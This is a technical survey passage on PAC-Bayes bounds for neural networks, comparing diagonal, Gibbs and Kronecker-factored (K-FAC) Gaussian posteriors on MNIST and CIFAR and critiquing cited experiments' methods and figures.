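He addressed this with the risk-complexity plot. The horizontal axis is the training error of the randomised predictor. The vertical axis is what he calls complexity, Catoni's bound, at its best β, minus the training error. A point's two coordinates add up to its bound, so points below the line x + y = 1 have non-vacuous bounds. Sweeping over noise levels gives many points for each method, and their lower-left edge shows the best trade-offs between training error and complexity that the method can reach. A star marks the best bound that the test set would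 allow.

Pitas used six datasets with 50,000 training examples each: MNIST and CIFAR-10 with all ten classes, and versions of both with the classes merged into five or two. The networks were fully connected with two hidden layers, of 300 units each for MNIST and 200 for CIFAR. He fixed the posterior's mean at the trained weights. Dziugaite and Roy had adjusted the means and variances together, which makes it impossible to tell whether a better bound comes from measuring a solution's noise tolerance more accurately or from finding a different solution.

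He compared three set-ups:

- an isotropic posterior, with one variance σ² for all weights, and a prior centred at zero with the same variance;
- the same posterior, with the prior centred at the random initialisation w₀;
- a diagonal posterior with a trained variance for each weight, and the prior centred at w₀.

In the isotropic set-ups the posterior and prior have equal variances, so the KL term is the squared distance between their means divided by 2σ². Moving the prior's centre from the origin to w₀ changes only that distance, from ‖w‖ to ‖w − w₀‖. On MNIST, moving the centre accounted for most of the improvement in the bound and made it non-vacuous even for the isotropic posterior. Training a separate variance for each of the network's roughly 330,000 weights barely tightened the bound further.

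On CIFAR every bound was vacuous, and none of the changes made a meaningful difference. This is little evidence about the posteriors, because Catoni's bound flattens out above the line x + y = 1, where large differences in the KL term hardly show on the plot. Comparing the KL terms themselves is more informative when the bound is vacuous.

### Trained variances against calculated ones

Pitas trained the variances with Flipout, which reduces the noise in the gradients, and running it for more than five passes over the data did not change the results. That usually counts as convergence, so one might conclude that a diagonal posterior has no advantage over an isotropic one.

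He then calculated the variances instead of training them. If the loss is quadratic around the trained weights, the best diagonal variance for weight i is σ²/(1 + nλσ²Hᵢᵢ), which requires only the diagonal of the Hessian. Pitas estimated this diagonal in one pass over the data. For each training input, he drew a label from the network's predicted probabilities, computed the gradient of that label's log-probability, and added the squared gradient for each weight to that weight's running total. On MNIST, the calculated variances gave bounds 5–10% better than the trained ones.

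Both posteriors are diagonal, with the same mean and the same type of prior, so the difference cannot come from the family. The optimiser missed a better diagonal posterior. The true shortfall could be larger, because the calculated variances are only approximately optimal: the loss is not exactly quadratic and the Hessian is an estimate. Some of the difference may come from the grids over which Pitas swept β and the prior's variance. Still, a flat training curve is weak evidence that a diagonal posterior has reached its limit, and anyone comparing a new family with a trained diagonal baseline should first check that the baseline beats the formula.

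These numbers are good for comparing methods, but they are not certificates, because the plotted complexity leaves out any allowance for sampling error. Pitas estimated training errors from 1,000 weight draws, and from only 100 for the calculated variances. His simple allowance for sampling error would add 0.06 to the estimated training error with 1,000 draws and 0.19 with 100, which is more than the effect he was measuring. He argues that this allowance is very pessimistic, since the estimates in the isotropic case hardly changed between 10 draws and 1,000.

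### A prior that has seen the data

To test the prior, Pitas optimised its variances together with the posterior's, one pair for each weight. In the notation used here, if weight i has curvature h and has moved a distance m from the prior's centre, the best prior variance is

$$\tau=\frac12\left[m^2+\sqrt{m^4+\frac{4m^2}{n\lambda h}}\right].$$

This prior is invalid because it depends on the training data. Since τ is at least m², the prior is wide for the weights that training moved far, and each weight's shift in mean adds at most half a nat.

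The result is still useful as a sanity check because, within the quadratic model, no valid choice of prior variances can give a diagonal posterior with the same means a better bound. It improved the MNIST bounds by a further 5–10%, so better prior variances exist in principle, but one would have to find them without the training data. Even then the bounds were far from tight, and on CIFAR they stayed vacuous.

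Pitas took this as evidence of an inherent limit of diagonal posteriors. That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, because Pitas never varied the prior's means, and no covariance can make up for a large distance between w and w₀. Testing whether the diagonal family is responsible requires changing the family, which Pitas did with a block-diagonal posterior, discussed in the next section.

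### Sampling from the Gibbs posterior

Ujváry and colleagues compared the diagonal posterior with the Gibbs posterior, which gives the lowest λ bound any family could achieve. The comparison requires samples from the Gibbs posterior and an estimate of its KL term.

The samples came from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the weight vector as a particle on a landscape whose height is minus the log-density. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows its motion in small steps using the gradient, and accepts or rejects the end point to correct for the error those steps introduce. Repeating this produces a chain of correlated weight vectors whose long-run distribution is the Gibbs posterior.

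The method needs gradients, so classification error cannot define the target distribution. Ujváry and colleagues used the usual training loss, cross-entropy, instead. They capped it by treating predicted probabilities below 10⁻⁴ as 10⁻⁴, and divided it by ln 10⁴ ≈ 9.2 so that it lies between 0 and 1. The samples therefore come from the best posterior for this scaled loss, L̃, with λ fixed at 1. They also give an estimated certificate for classification error, but another posterior might give a lower one.

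The KL term is harder because of the normalising constant. Thermodynamic integration, a technique from physics, replaces that average over the whole prior with a series of easier ones. Let the data count only partially, by a fraction t between 0 and 1:

$$q_t(w)=\frac{p(w)\,e^{-tn\lambda\tilde L(w)}}{Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\mathbb{E}_{w\sim P}\big[e^{-tn\lambda\tilde L(w)}\big].$$

At t = 0 this is the prior, with Z₀ = 1, and at t = 1 it is the Gibbs posterior. Differentiating gives −d ln Z_t/dt = nλL̃(Q_t), and integrating from 0 to 1 gives −ln Z₁. Inserting this into the definition of the KL divergence leaves

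$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_1\|P)=n\lambda\int_0^1\big[\tilde L(Q_t)-\tilde L(Q_1)\big]\,dt.$$

The KL term is nλ times the area between the curve of average training loss against t and the curve's final level. This area is small if the loss drops while the data are still weighted lightly, and large if the loss stays high until they are weighted heavily, as happens with random labels. In practice, one runs chains at several values of t (7 for ten-class MNIST and about a dozen for the smaller networks) and computes the area numerically.

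The curve never rises, because its slope is minus nλ times the variance of the loss under Q_t. A sum that uses the left end of each interval therefore always overestimates the area, which is safe. Ujváry and colleagues used the trapezium rule, which is more accurate but overestimates only where the curve is convex. Their proof that the curve is always convex contains a sign error. As a counterexample, suppose that 90% of the prior's weight vectors have loss 1, the rest have loss 0, and nλ = ln 9. The exact value of −ln Z₁ is 1.61. With a single interval, the trapezium rule gives 1.54, which is too low, and the left-endpoint rule gives 1.98. The error may well be harmless on MNIST, where the loss falls steeply at first, but a rigorous certificate would need the left-endpoint rule.

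### Three ways to allow for sampling error

A certificate also has to account for the finite number of samples. The usual method assumes that the samples are independent, but samples from a chain are not, so Ujváry and colleagues tried three alternatives.

In the first, they thinned the chains until the remaining samples were roughly uncorrelated, then treated them as independent. In the second, they used a confidence interval designed for chains, which is valid only in the limit of infinitely many samples. The third avoids thermodynamic integration. It relies on the inequality

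$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le n\lambda\tilde L(G)+\mathrm{KL}(G\|P),$$

where Q is whatever distribution the chains really sample and G is now the trained diagonal posterior. This holds provided that KL(Q‖Q*) is no more than KL(G‖Q*) + nλL̃(Q), in other words provided that the chains are not much further from the Gibbs posterior than the diagonal Gaussian is. It is the mildest of the three assumptions.

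They ran four chains of 5,000 samples for each dataset and value of t, and discarded the first 50 samples of each chain. Thinning reduced the remaining 19,800 samples to between 1,000 and 3,000. The prior had variance 0.03 and was centred at a random initialisation, and the diagonal posteriors had the same prior and λ.

### Results on MNIST

The experiments covered three tasks, each run with all 60,000 training images and again with half of them. The first was binary MNIST (odd against even digits), with one hidden layer of 20 units and 15,742 weights. The second was ten-class MNIST shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, with 43,018 weights, and the third was ordinary MNIST, with 118,282 weights. The table shows classification error and certificates from the thinned chains.

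| Task | Training error, diagonal → Gibbs | KL/n, diagonal → Gibbs | Certificate, diagonal → Gibbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, half | 9.2% → 5.6% | 0.0106 → 0.0205 | 16.0% → 13.4% |
| Binary, all | 9.6% → 4.0% | 0.0105 → 0.0195 | 16.4% → 10.8% |
| 14 × 14, half | 13.5% → 9.5% | 0.0148 → 0.0477 | 24.5% → 23.8% |
| 14 × 14, all | 13.9% → 7.0% | 0.0140 → 0.0381 | 23.8% → 18.6% |
| Ten-class, half | 12.6% → 9.0% | 0.0199 → 0.0428 | 23.0% → 22.5% |
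| Ten-class, all | 12.4% → 6.5% | 0.0196 → 0.0334 | 20.7% → 17.6% |

(The paper prints 18.9% for the Gibbs posterior in the third row. The figure here is from the thesis by Ujváry, because no certificate below about 21% is possible with that training error and KL term. For the diagonal posterior in the last row, the thesis gives 22.9% in one table and 20.7% in another.)

The Gibbs posterior has the lower certificate in every row, and on these figures the whole gain comes from lower training error. On binary MNIST the KL term nearly doubled, rising by about 540 nats, while the training error fell by 5.6 percentage points. For a predictor like this diagonal one, a drop of one percentage point in training error offsets about 280 nats of KL, so the lower training error more than made up for the larger KL term.

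A richer posterior can tighten a bound by giving the same predictions with a smaller KL term, as in the example of two weights that matter only through their sum. It can also tighten the bound with a larger KL term, if it improves accuracy enough to compensate. Comparing KL terms alone would then wrongly favour the diagonal posterior.

Whether the KL term really rose is less certain, because the figures in the table are deliberately conservative. The confidence interval for chains gives a certificate of 7.0% on binary MNIST. With a training error of 4.0%, that certificate requires KL/n to be at most 0.0078, which is below the diagonal posterior's 0.0105.

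There is also direct evidence of overestimation. With λ = 1, the Gibbs posterior minimises L̃(Q) + KL/n, so with exact samples and an exact KL term its sum could not exceed the diagonal posterior's. Yet the reported sum is higher for the Gibbs samples in four of the six rows. For ten-class MNIST with half the data, it is 0.0324 + 0.0428 = 0.0752 for the Gibbs samples and 0.0430 + 0.0199 = 0.0629 for the diagonal posterior. Ujváry and colleagues suspected overestimation because their cross-entropy certificates mostly favoured the diagonal posterior. The safety margins added at each value of t are a likely cause.

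### How much of the gap belongs to the family

The diagonal posterior in these experiments came from 150 passes of stochastic gradient descent, which may not have found the best diagonal posterior. The 5.6-point gap on binary MNIST therefore combines the family term with the optimiser term, as Ujváry acknowledges.

The published numbers are enough to partly separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the diagonal form. With half the data, the diagonal posterior had a KL term of 0.0106 × 30,000 = 318 nats. With all the data, it had 630 nats and a slightly higher training error. But one could certify the posterior trained on half the data on all 60,000 images, since the prior does not depend on any of them. Its error on those images would be about 9.5%, the average of 9.2% on the half it was trained on and roughly 9.8%, its test error, on the other half. With 318 nats and the same allowance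 for sampling, the certificate would be about 14.7%. So there is a diagonal posterior with a tighter certificate than the published one, and at least 1.7 of the 5.6 points come from the optimiser. In the other two tasks, the KL term also roughly doubled when the data doubled, while the training error hardly changed.

This also weakens the thesis's conclusion that the gap between the posteriors grows with the amount of data. Ujváry found that the gap grows because the Gibbs certificates improve and the diagonal ones barely change. But a diagonal posterior that doesn't improve when its training set doubles is more likely to be badly optimised than to have reached the limit of its family. The quadratic model supports this explanation, because its gap per training example shrinks as n grows.

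The main weakness of the Gibbs calculation is its assumption that the chains have converged. If they sample a distribution Q other than their target Q*, the KL term for Q includes an extra KL(Q‖Q*), which the calculation sets to zero. The R̂ statistic, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, was close to 1, which suggests convergence. But no such statistic can detect a region that none of the chains has visited. Some chains for ten-class MNIST also accepted fewer than 40% of their proposed moves.

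The third method depends least on convergence. Its reported certificate for binary MNIST is 11.8%, but that figure corresponds to the raw training error of 4.0%. With the first method's allowance for finite sampling, it would be about 13.6%. The diagonal certificate is 14.7%, so the gap on the most cautious reading is only about one percentage point. The confidence interval for chains gives a gap of more than seven points, since it puts the diagonal posterior at 14.5%. The diagonal family probably loosens the bound on this small network, but the experiment does not establish by how much.

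Fixing λ at 1 is another limitation. Because L̃ is cross-entropy divided by 9.2, λ = 1 gives the data only about a ninth of the weight they would have in an ordinary Bayesian posterior. A larger λ would lower the training error and raise the KL term, and might give a better certificate for classification error. Ujváry and colleagues found no benefit from letting λ vary when training the diagonal posteriors, but they did not repeat the chains at other values of λ.

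### Larger networks

Maurer, Mirzaei and Pontil (2025) use the same temperature integral in *Generalization of Gibbs and Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms in the Interpolation Regime*, and came across the earlier paper only after submitting theirs. They sampled with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent on small batches with added noise. It takes much less computation than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and their smallest network had 392,500 weights. On ten-class MNIST, a fully connected network had an estimated bound of 24.7%, against 31.6% for the best diagonal posterior that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained on the same architecture with a data-free prior. For a convolutional network, the figures were 20.3% and 21.7%.

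The fully connected network again had the better bound because its lower training error outweighed its larger KL term. Its training error was 1.2%, against 9.5% for the diagonal posterior, and its bound implies a KL/n of about 0.23, against 0.14.

These bounds are not certificates. The sampler is too crude for the known error guarantees to be useful, so Maurer and colleagues calibrated its estimate of the KL term on random labels, for which the true error in a two-class problem is 50%. They found the smallest factor by which they could multiply the estimated KL term for random labels and still get a bound of at least 50%, then applied that factor to the real labels. In their two-class MNIST experiment the factor was 0.77, so the calibration tightened the bound. However, requiring a valid bound on random labels gives only a minimum for their KL term. The true KL term, and therefore the correct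 factor, could be larger, in which case the calibrated bound could be too low. The comparison also mixes priors, since Maurer and colleagues used a wide Gaussian centred at zero. Their bounds held on the test data in every case they tried.

A third possibility is to avoid sampling. Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, analyse an integral of this kind mathematically, using tools for models in which many different parameter values give the same predictions. They obtain explicit bounds for matrix completion and ReLU networks that are much tighter than classical complexity bounds. Their analysis describes how Gibbs posteriors behave in such models, but it does not measure how far a particular trained Gaussian falls short of the Gibbs posterior.

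### An order of tests, from cheap to costly

Most of these tests take far less work than building a new posterior family, so they are worth running first. The data, network and inequality should stay the same within each test.

1. Split the KL term into the part from the shift in means, ‖w − w₀‖²/2σ², and the part from the variances. This takes seconds. If the shift in means dominates, the problem is the prior or the training of the means, and correlations will not help much.

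2. Replace the trained variances with a single shared variance and try a few dozen values, plotting training error against the KL term. If the trained variances do no better than this, they have achieved nothing, though the reason is still open.

3. Calculate the diagonal variances from the curvature, which takes one pass over the data plus the evaluation. If they beat the trained ones, the optimiser is at fault, and they also make a good starting point for further training.

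4. Certify a diagonal posterior trained on half the data on the whole training set. If it beats the posterior trained on everything, the optimiser is again at fault. This costs one more training run.

5. Optimise the prior's variances on the training data, knowing that the result is invalid. A large improvement means that it is worth looking for better prior variances by legitimate means. A small one rules out the prior's variances as the cause, but says nothing about its means.

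6. Fit one richer covariance with the same mean and prior. This is the first test that can implicate the family directly, and it is only as good as the diagonal baseline that survives tests 3 and 4. Pitas's block-diagonal experiments took between 25 and 33 hours per dataset, including a sweep over 400 settings.

7. Sample from the Gibbs posterior of a scaled-down network. For ten-class MNIST with 118,282 weights, one chain at t = 1 took 5 hours, so four chains at each of seven values of t come to as much as 140 hours of computation.

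The last test takes a lot of computation, but it is the only one that shows how much *any* richer posterior could gain with a given prior. For ten-class MNIST, the estimated Gibbs certificate was 17.6%, or 12.7% with the confidence interval for chains, while the test error was 6.9%. If those estimates are roughly right, even a perfect posterior would leave a gap of 6 to 11 percentage points between the certificate and the test error with this prior and λ = 1.

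## Kronecker and curvature-aligned posteriors

A full covariance matrix is impractical even for a small network, so a posterior with correlated weights has to leave out some correlations. One natural choice is to follow the layout of a layer's weight matrix, in which weights in the same row share an output neuron and weights in the same column share an input. Most structured posteriors in this field correlate weights along rows and columns.

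### The matrix-normal posterior

Take a layer whose weight matrix W has d_out rows, one for each neuron, and d_in columns, one for each input. Fill a matrix E of the same shape with independent standard Gaussian noise and set

$$W=M+AEB,$$

where M is the posterior mean and A and B are square matrices. Multiplying by A on the left mixes the rows of E, which correlates the weights running from one input to different neurons. Multiplying by B on the right mixes the columns, which correlates the weights entering one neuron. The resulting distribution is the matrix-normal. With U = AAᵀ and V = BᵀB, any two weights have covariance

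$$\mathrm{Cov}(W_{ij},W_{kl})=U_{ik}V_{jl}.$$

The matrix of all these products is the Kronecker product V ⊗ U. For a layer with 784 inputs and 600 neurons, U and V have 488,020 distinct entries between them, barely more than the layer's 470,400 weights. The KL term is cheap too. Against an isotropic prior with mean W₀ and variance σ², and with d = d_out·d_in, it is

$$\frac12\left[\frac{\|M-W_0\|^2}{\sigma^2}+\frac{\mathrm{tr}\,U\;\mathrm{tr}\,V}{\sigma^2}-d+d\ln\sigma^2-d_{\text{in}}\ln\det U-d_{\text{out}}\ln\det V\right],$$

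so the only determinants are those of the two small matrices.

The product form also forces every neuron in the layer to have the same pattern of correlations among its incoming weights, even if one neuron responds to the top of the image and another to the bottom.

Correlations between layers are missing because each layer draws its own E. In a network with ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, doubling a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every prediction unchanged. This flat direction involves the weights of two layers, so no layer-by-layer posterior can put extra noise along it.

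### The counterexample and its repair

One might expect the matrix-normal family to contain every diagonal Gaussian, so that switching to it could never hurt. It does not, as Huang, Touati and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Neural Network with Kronecker Flow*, showed with a layer of two neurons and three inputs. Suppose that the data call for these variances, with ε well below 1:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
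|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 1 | ε | ε |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a Kronecker covariance, the variance of weight (i, j) is UᵢᵢVⱼⱼ, so the two rows of the table must be proportional. The first row requires V₁₁/V₂₂ = 1/ε and the second requires V₁₁/V₂₂ = 1.

For ε = 0.1, the best posterior with diagonal U and V has variances 0.33, 0.13 and 0.13 in the first row and 1.67, 0.67 and 0.67 in the second. In the quadratic model, its objective is 0.41 nats worse than that of a plain diagonal posterior, or 0.07 nats per weight. Dziugaite and Roy's entire KL term was about 0.01 nats per weight, so a much milder mismatch could still matter.

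Huang and colleagues also tested the restriction in a simulation. They drew random Gaussian targets with correlated entries and fitted each by minimising the KL divergence. The Kronecker family with diagonal factors consistently did worse than the plain diagonal family. It also gave a worse certificate for LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, at 13.0% against 10.8% for the plain diagonal posterior. But when they trained the same network as an ordinary Bayesian neural network, the diagonal Kronecker form had the lower test error, 0.67% against 0.92%. They suggest that having fewer parameters made it easier to optimise.

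Their repair gives every weight its own scale before the mixing:

$$W=M+A(E\circ S)B,$$

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry and S is a matrix of positive numbers. Setting A and B to the identity gives every diagonal Gaussian. The determinant stays simple:

$$\det\Sigma=\det(A)^{2d_{\text{in}}}\det(B)^{2d_{\text{out}}}\prod_{i,j}S_{ij}^2.$$

Huang and colleagues then made A and B lower triangular with ones on the diagonal. Both determinants are then 1, so ln det Σ is the sum of the 2 ln Sᵢⱼ. This version still includes every diagonal Gaussian and every matrix-normal posterior, because U and V each split into triangular factors of this kind and a diagonal factor, which S can absorb. It excludes some distributions that general A and B allow, because with a free S, rotating the noise can produce covariances that triangular mixing cannot.

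They trained A, B and S by gradient descent and got lower certificates than with a diagonal posterior in four of five comparisons. The mixing matrices can instead be calculated from the curvature of the loss, which avoids a difficulty in the diagonal experiments, where trained variances were worse than calculated ones.

### Where the factors come from

For a single training example, let a be the vector of inputs to the layer. The loss depends on the layer's weights only through the outputs Wa. If C is the Hessian of the loss with respect to those outputs, then the Hessian with respect to the weights is exactly aaᵀ ⊗ C. The layer's part of H is the average of this product over the training set. K-FAC, short for Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces the average of the products with the product of the averages:

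$$H_{\text{layer}}\approx\overline{aa^\top}\otimes\overline{C}.$$

The first factor describes which inputs tend to be active together, and the second describes how sensitive the loss is to each combination of outputs. The loss curves sharply along a combination of weights if that combination responds to a strong input pattern and affects outputs to which the loss is sensitive.

Martens and Grosse introduced K-FAC in 2015 to speed up training. C is usually estimated by averaging ggᵀ, where g is the gradient backpropagated to the layer's outputs, using labels drawn from the network's own predictions. The name K-FAC now covers several variants, and the tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) sorts them by the curvature matrix each one approximates. Anyone building a posterior should check which variant a software library computes, because some variants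 use the true labels, which give gradients close to zero when the network fits its training data.

K-FAC omits curvature between layers, and it is also inaccurate within a layer when a and C vary together. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. On half of the examples only input 1 is active and only output 1 affects the loss, and on the other half the same holds for input 2 and output 2. Two of the four weights then have curvature and two have none, but K-FAC spreads the total evenly over all four. If the true curvature gives nλσ²h = 9 for each of the two sharp weights, the K-FAC posterior is 1.1 nats worse than an ordinary diagonal posterior, which is exact here.

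### Adding the prior

Under the quadratic model, the best covariance is the inverse of nλH + I/σ². Both terms are Kronecker products, but their sum generally is not, so it cannot be inverted factor by factor.

Ritter and colleagues, who first turned K-FAC into a posterior for neural networks in 2018, avoided this problem by adding a share of the prior precision to each factor separately. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) points out that this artificially concentrates the posterior. In units of the prior precision 1/σ², if l and r are eigenvalues of the input and output factors, the correct posterior precision along the corresponding direction is lr + 1. Adding the prior to each factor separately gives (l + 1)(r + 1), which is larger by l + r.

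That error falls on flat directions, where it does the most harm to a PAC-Bayes bound. With l = 100 and r = 0, the data do not constrain the direction, so the posterior should keep the prior's variance there, which adds nothing to the KL divergence. The shortcut cuts the variance to 1/101 of the prior's and adds 1.8 nats. A layer with one strong input pattern has such a direction for every flat output direction, so 100 flat output directions would add 180 nats without improving the fit to the data.

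The remedy in the local-linearization paper is to compute the eigenvectors of the two factors. Adding a multiple of the identity doesn't change the eigenvectors, so one can add the prior exactly to each product lr of the factors' eigenvalues.

*Estimating Model Uncertainty of Neural Networks in Sparse Information Form* (2020) makes a second correction using the same eigenvectors. It keeps them as axes but measures the curvature along each one directly instead of using the product lr. In the example with two inputs and two outputs, the axes are the weights themselves, and measuring along them recovers the true curvature. The remaining error is in the axes, since the eigenvectors of a Kronecker product only approximate those of H.

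A posterior with Kronecker eigenvectors as its axes and a free variance along each axis is a special case of the general repaired form M + A(E∘S)B, where A and B are rotations instead of triangular matrices. Rotations don't change the determinant or trace of the covariance, so with an isotropic prior the KL term has the same formula as for a diagonal posterior, with the variances Sᵢⱼ² replacing the variances of the individual weights. Adapting code for a diagonal posterior takes little more than two extra matrix multiplications per layer.

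### Correlating each neuron's incoming weights

Pitas used only the input factor. He gave each neuron an independent Gaussian over its incoming weights, with a curvature matrix equal to the average of aaᵀ for that layer. In matrix form this is M + EB, with no mixing of rows. The prior is easy to include because it adds to the single factor, so one calculation per layer gives the posterior at every noise level. Pitas justified the simplification with an upper bound on a squared-error loss, which assumes that only the second derivatives matter in each layer.

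The correlated posterior improved the bound by 8.2% on ten-class MNIST, 7.5% on five-class and 4.4% on two-class, even though the diagonal posterior it was compared with had the advantage of prior variances fitted, invalidly, to the training data. The gains came at medium to low training error, and the complexity term fell by about 10% on the ten- and five-class tasks. As before, the figures leave out the allowance for sampling error, but this should matter little to the comparison because both posteriors used 1,000 weight draws.

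This is better evidence for correlations than the earlier tests, because the means were the same, no optimiser had to find the covariance, and the new family does not contain the diagonal one. Pitas gave every neuron in a layer the same noise distribution, regardless of how much the neuron affected the output. A diagonal posterior can vary the noise according to each neuron's importance, but it still performed worse.

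A neuron's incoming weights are a good place to look for the earlier case of one sharp direction shared by many weights. Suppose a neuron has 300 inputs, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. If a is the vector of inputs, the average of aaᵀ has ½ on its diagonal and ¼ everywhere else. The off-diagonal entries are not zero because the inputs have nonzero means. The largest eigenvalue is 75.25, along the direction in which all 300 weights increase equally, and the other 299 eigenvalues are 0.25.

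Suppose nλσ² times the curvature of the loss in the neuron's output is 0.1. The extra training loss and the KL term for this neuron then add up to 7.3 nats under the best diagonal posterior and 4.8 under the best correlated one. The diagonal figure is 0.024 nats per weight, the same order of magnitude as in real experiments. In a layer of 300 such neurons, the correlated posterior would reduce the total by about 770 nats, lowering the λ bound by 2.6 percentage points at λ = 1 and n = 60,000. Real images add further correlations. For example, two neighbouring pixels that are nearly always equally dark affect a neuron only through the sum of their weights.

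### Noise along the Hessian's eigenvectors

In *Dissecting Hessian*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found that the Hessian of each layer in their trained networks was close to a Kronecker product, which also explains its few large eigenvalues. They used both factors to build a Gaussian posterior that is diagonal in the eigenbasis of the layer-wise Hessian. Training fits one variance for each eigenvector instead of one for each weight.

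One version keeps the basis fixed, while another updates it during training because optimising a bound moves the posterior mean, and the sharp directions may be different at the new mean. With an outdated basis, the posterior has some of the diagonal family's problem, in that its noise is too narrow because its axes point the wrong way. Updating the basis cannot remove the Kronecker error, and the old variances do not carry over exactly to the new axes.

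For a network with 600 hidden units on two-class MNIST, the certificate fell from 15.4% with a diagonal posterior to 12.0%. The baseline is credible because it is slightly better than the 16.1% that Dziugaite and Roy reported for a network of that size. If the training error stayed at their 2.8%, with 55,000 examples, the KL term would have fallen from about 4,800 nats to about 3,100.

On ten classes, the certificate of a two-layer network fell from 41.7% with a diagonal posterior to 21.5% with rotated axes. Using the same general recipe and a prior centred at the initialisation, Huang and colleagues certified diagonal posteriors at 23.8% for one hidden layer of 600 units and 25.9% for two. The architectures differ, so these figures do not give an exact correction, but they suggest that a well-optimised diagonal posterior could have closed most of the 20-point gap. A gain of two to four points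 over these better baselines would be in line with the 3.4 points on two classes. Rotating the axes may also have made the optimisation easier, which is a real benefit but little evidence of the diagonal family's limits.

On random labels, no valid two-class certificate can fall much below 50%, and choosing better axes for the posterior also helps less. *De-randomized PAC-Bayes Margin Bounds* (Banerjee, Chen and Zhou, 2020) reports that the curvature at the trained weights and their distance from the initialisation both grew as more of the labels were randomised. Better axes reduce the curvature's contribution to the bound but not the distance's.

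Banerjee and colleagues also used a posterior shaped by the Hessian, in a bound for the deterministic network, but theirs is diagonal, with variances calculated from only the Hessian's diagonal entries. The term "Hessian-based posterior" covers both this kind and posteriors with rotated axes, but only those with rotated axes can represent correlations.

### Where the approximation weakens

Wu and colleagues found weaker structure in networks trained with batch normalisation. This method rescales each unit's values to mean zero and a fixed variance across a batch of examples, then applies a learned scale and shift. The 300-input neuron illustrates one reason for the weaker structure. If normalisation acts directly on the layer's inputs and the learned shift is small, the inputs' means disappear, the average of aaᵀ becomes a multiple of the identity, and the diagonal posterior is already optimal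 for that neuron. Correlated noise then offers less benefit, at least on the input side.

The approximation is also worse in the early layers of deep networks, probably because the effect of an early layer's output on the loss depends on which later units are active, which in turn depends on the input. K-FAC ignores this dependence between a and C.

Little work in this literature covers Transformers, but one recent measurement is relevant. *Rethinking Bregman Divergences in Kronecker-Factored Optimizers* (2026) compared the eigenvectors of the Hessian with those of the gradient covariance, a common substitute that takes less computation. The comparison used the attention layers of a small Transformer trained on movie-review sentences. The eigenvectors for the five largest eigenvalues overlapped by 0.75 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. For eigenvalues ranked 180 to 200, the overlap was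 about 0.1.

Gradients may be enough to align a posterior with the few sharpest directions, and each of these can reduce the KL term by hundreds of nats when it involves many weights. Gradients do not reliably identify moderately sharp directions. However, poorly chosen axes can only loosen a certificate, not invalidate it, so one can still use gradient-based axes and measure the curvature along each.

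### Later uses, 2022 to 2026

In *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022) counted the directions sharp enough to matter, which they took to be those with Hessian eigenvalues above a threshold proportional to 1/(n − 1). In an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 600 units and about 0.8 million weights, 2,429 directions (0.3%) exceeded it. Their posterior stays wide along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, and they calculated a bound of 32% analytically from the eigenvalues, without the usual numerical optimisation.

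They also traced the fast decay of the eigenvalues to the data. For each layer, the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix, a close relative of the Hessian, are at most a constant times those of the average of aaᵀ, each repeated once per output. The constant grows with the norms of the later layers' weights. If a few patterns dominate the inputs, few directions in weight space can be sharp, which may be why Pitas did as well as he did with only the input factor.

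Even a posterior with perfectly aligned axes has to narrow along those 2,429 directions, which adds to the KL term. If it needed a tenth of the prior's standard deviation along each, they would add about 4,400 nats, close to the whole KL term of Dziugaite and Roy. Many of the directions probably need less narrowing than that, but rotating the posterior still removes only the extra KL caused by the diagonal posterior's misaligned axes.

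Schnaus, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Expressive Priors for Generalization and Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks*, used Kronecker structure for the prior as well. They fitted a K-FAC posterior on one dataset and made it the prior for another, which is valid because the bound concerns only the second dataset. The new precision is then a sum of three Kronecker products: the new curvature, the old curvature and the original isotropic term. To keep the representation compact, they replaced the sum with the closest single Kronecker product, which they found by updating each factor in turn with the other held fixed. They measured closeness by the squared differences between matrix entries, which the large entries dominate. The KL term depends on the logarithms of the eigenvalues, so small eigenvalues matter as much as large ones, and a product that fits the matrix entries well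 may still approximate the KL term poorly.

Schnaus and colleagues also scaled the new curvature, the prior's precision and the overall covariance separately in each layer. They chose these scales by minimising an approximate bound that replaces the training error with the quadratic model, so tuning requires no further passes over the data. This gave better bounds than a thorough grid search.

With a prior learned on MNIST and a posterior learned on NotMNIST, which has images of letters in ten classes, the best bound on LeNet-5's error was 88.5%, compared with the 90% error expected from guessing. Starting from an isotropic prior centred at zero, each component of the method lowered the bound. However, the comparison includes no diagonal posterior with the same learned means, so it is unknown how much the correlations contributed.

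More recent work has mostly used curvature-aligned posteriors in proofs. *Information-Theoretic Perspectives on Optimizers* (2025) uses a posterior with an inverse-Hessian covariance in a PAC-Bayes theorem to explain which properties of a trained network favour generalisation. The theorem assumes a minimum of the *true* loss, which nobody can observe. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) derives the covariance by minimising an upper bound on the KL term, subject to a limit on how much the noise may disturb the network's output. The resulting posterior has less variance in sensitive directions, as in the quadratic model, and leads to bounds in terms of the norms of the weight matrices.

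*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) simplifies the sum of logarithms for models linear in their weights by replacing every term with the largest. This gives a generalisation gap of order (r/n) ln(1 + σ²μ_max), where r is the number of non-zero eigenvalues. The result is easy to interpret but loses the benefit of fast eigenvalue decay, because an eigenvalue barely above zero counts as much as the largest one.

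Outside PAC-Bayes, K-FAC remains a standard way to estimate a network's uncertainty. *σTransfer* (2026) lists it between the full and the diagonal Gaussian as a compromise between accuracy and computation, along with "last-layer" versions that put noise only on the final layer. Those versions are attractive for a certificate because the final layer is small, so even a full covariance may be feasible there. However, the KL term is infinite unless the prior fixes the earlier layers at the same values, so one would have to train those layers on separate data.

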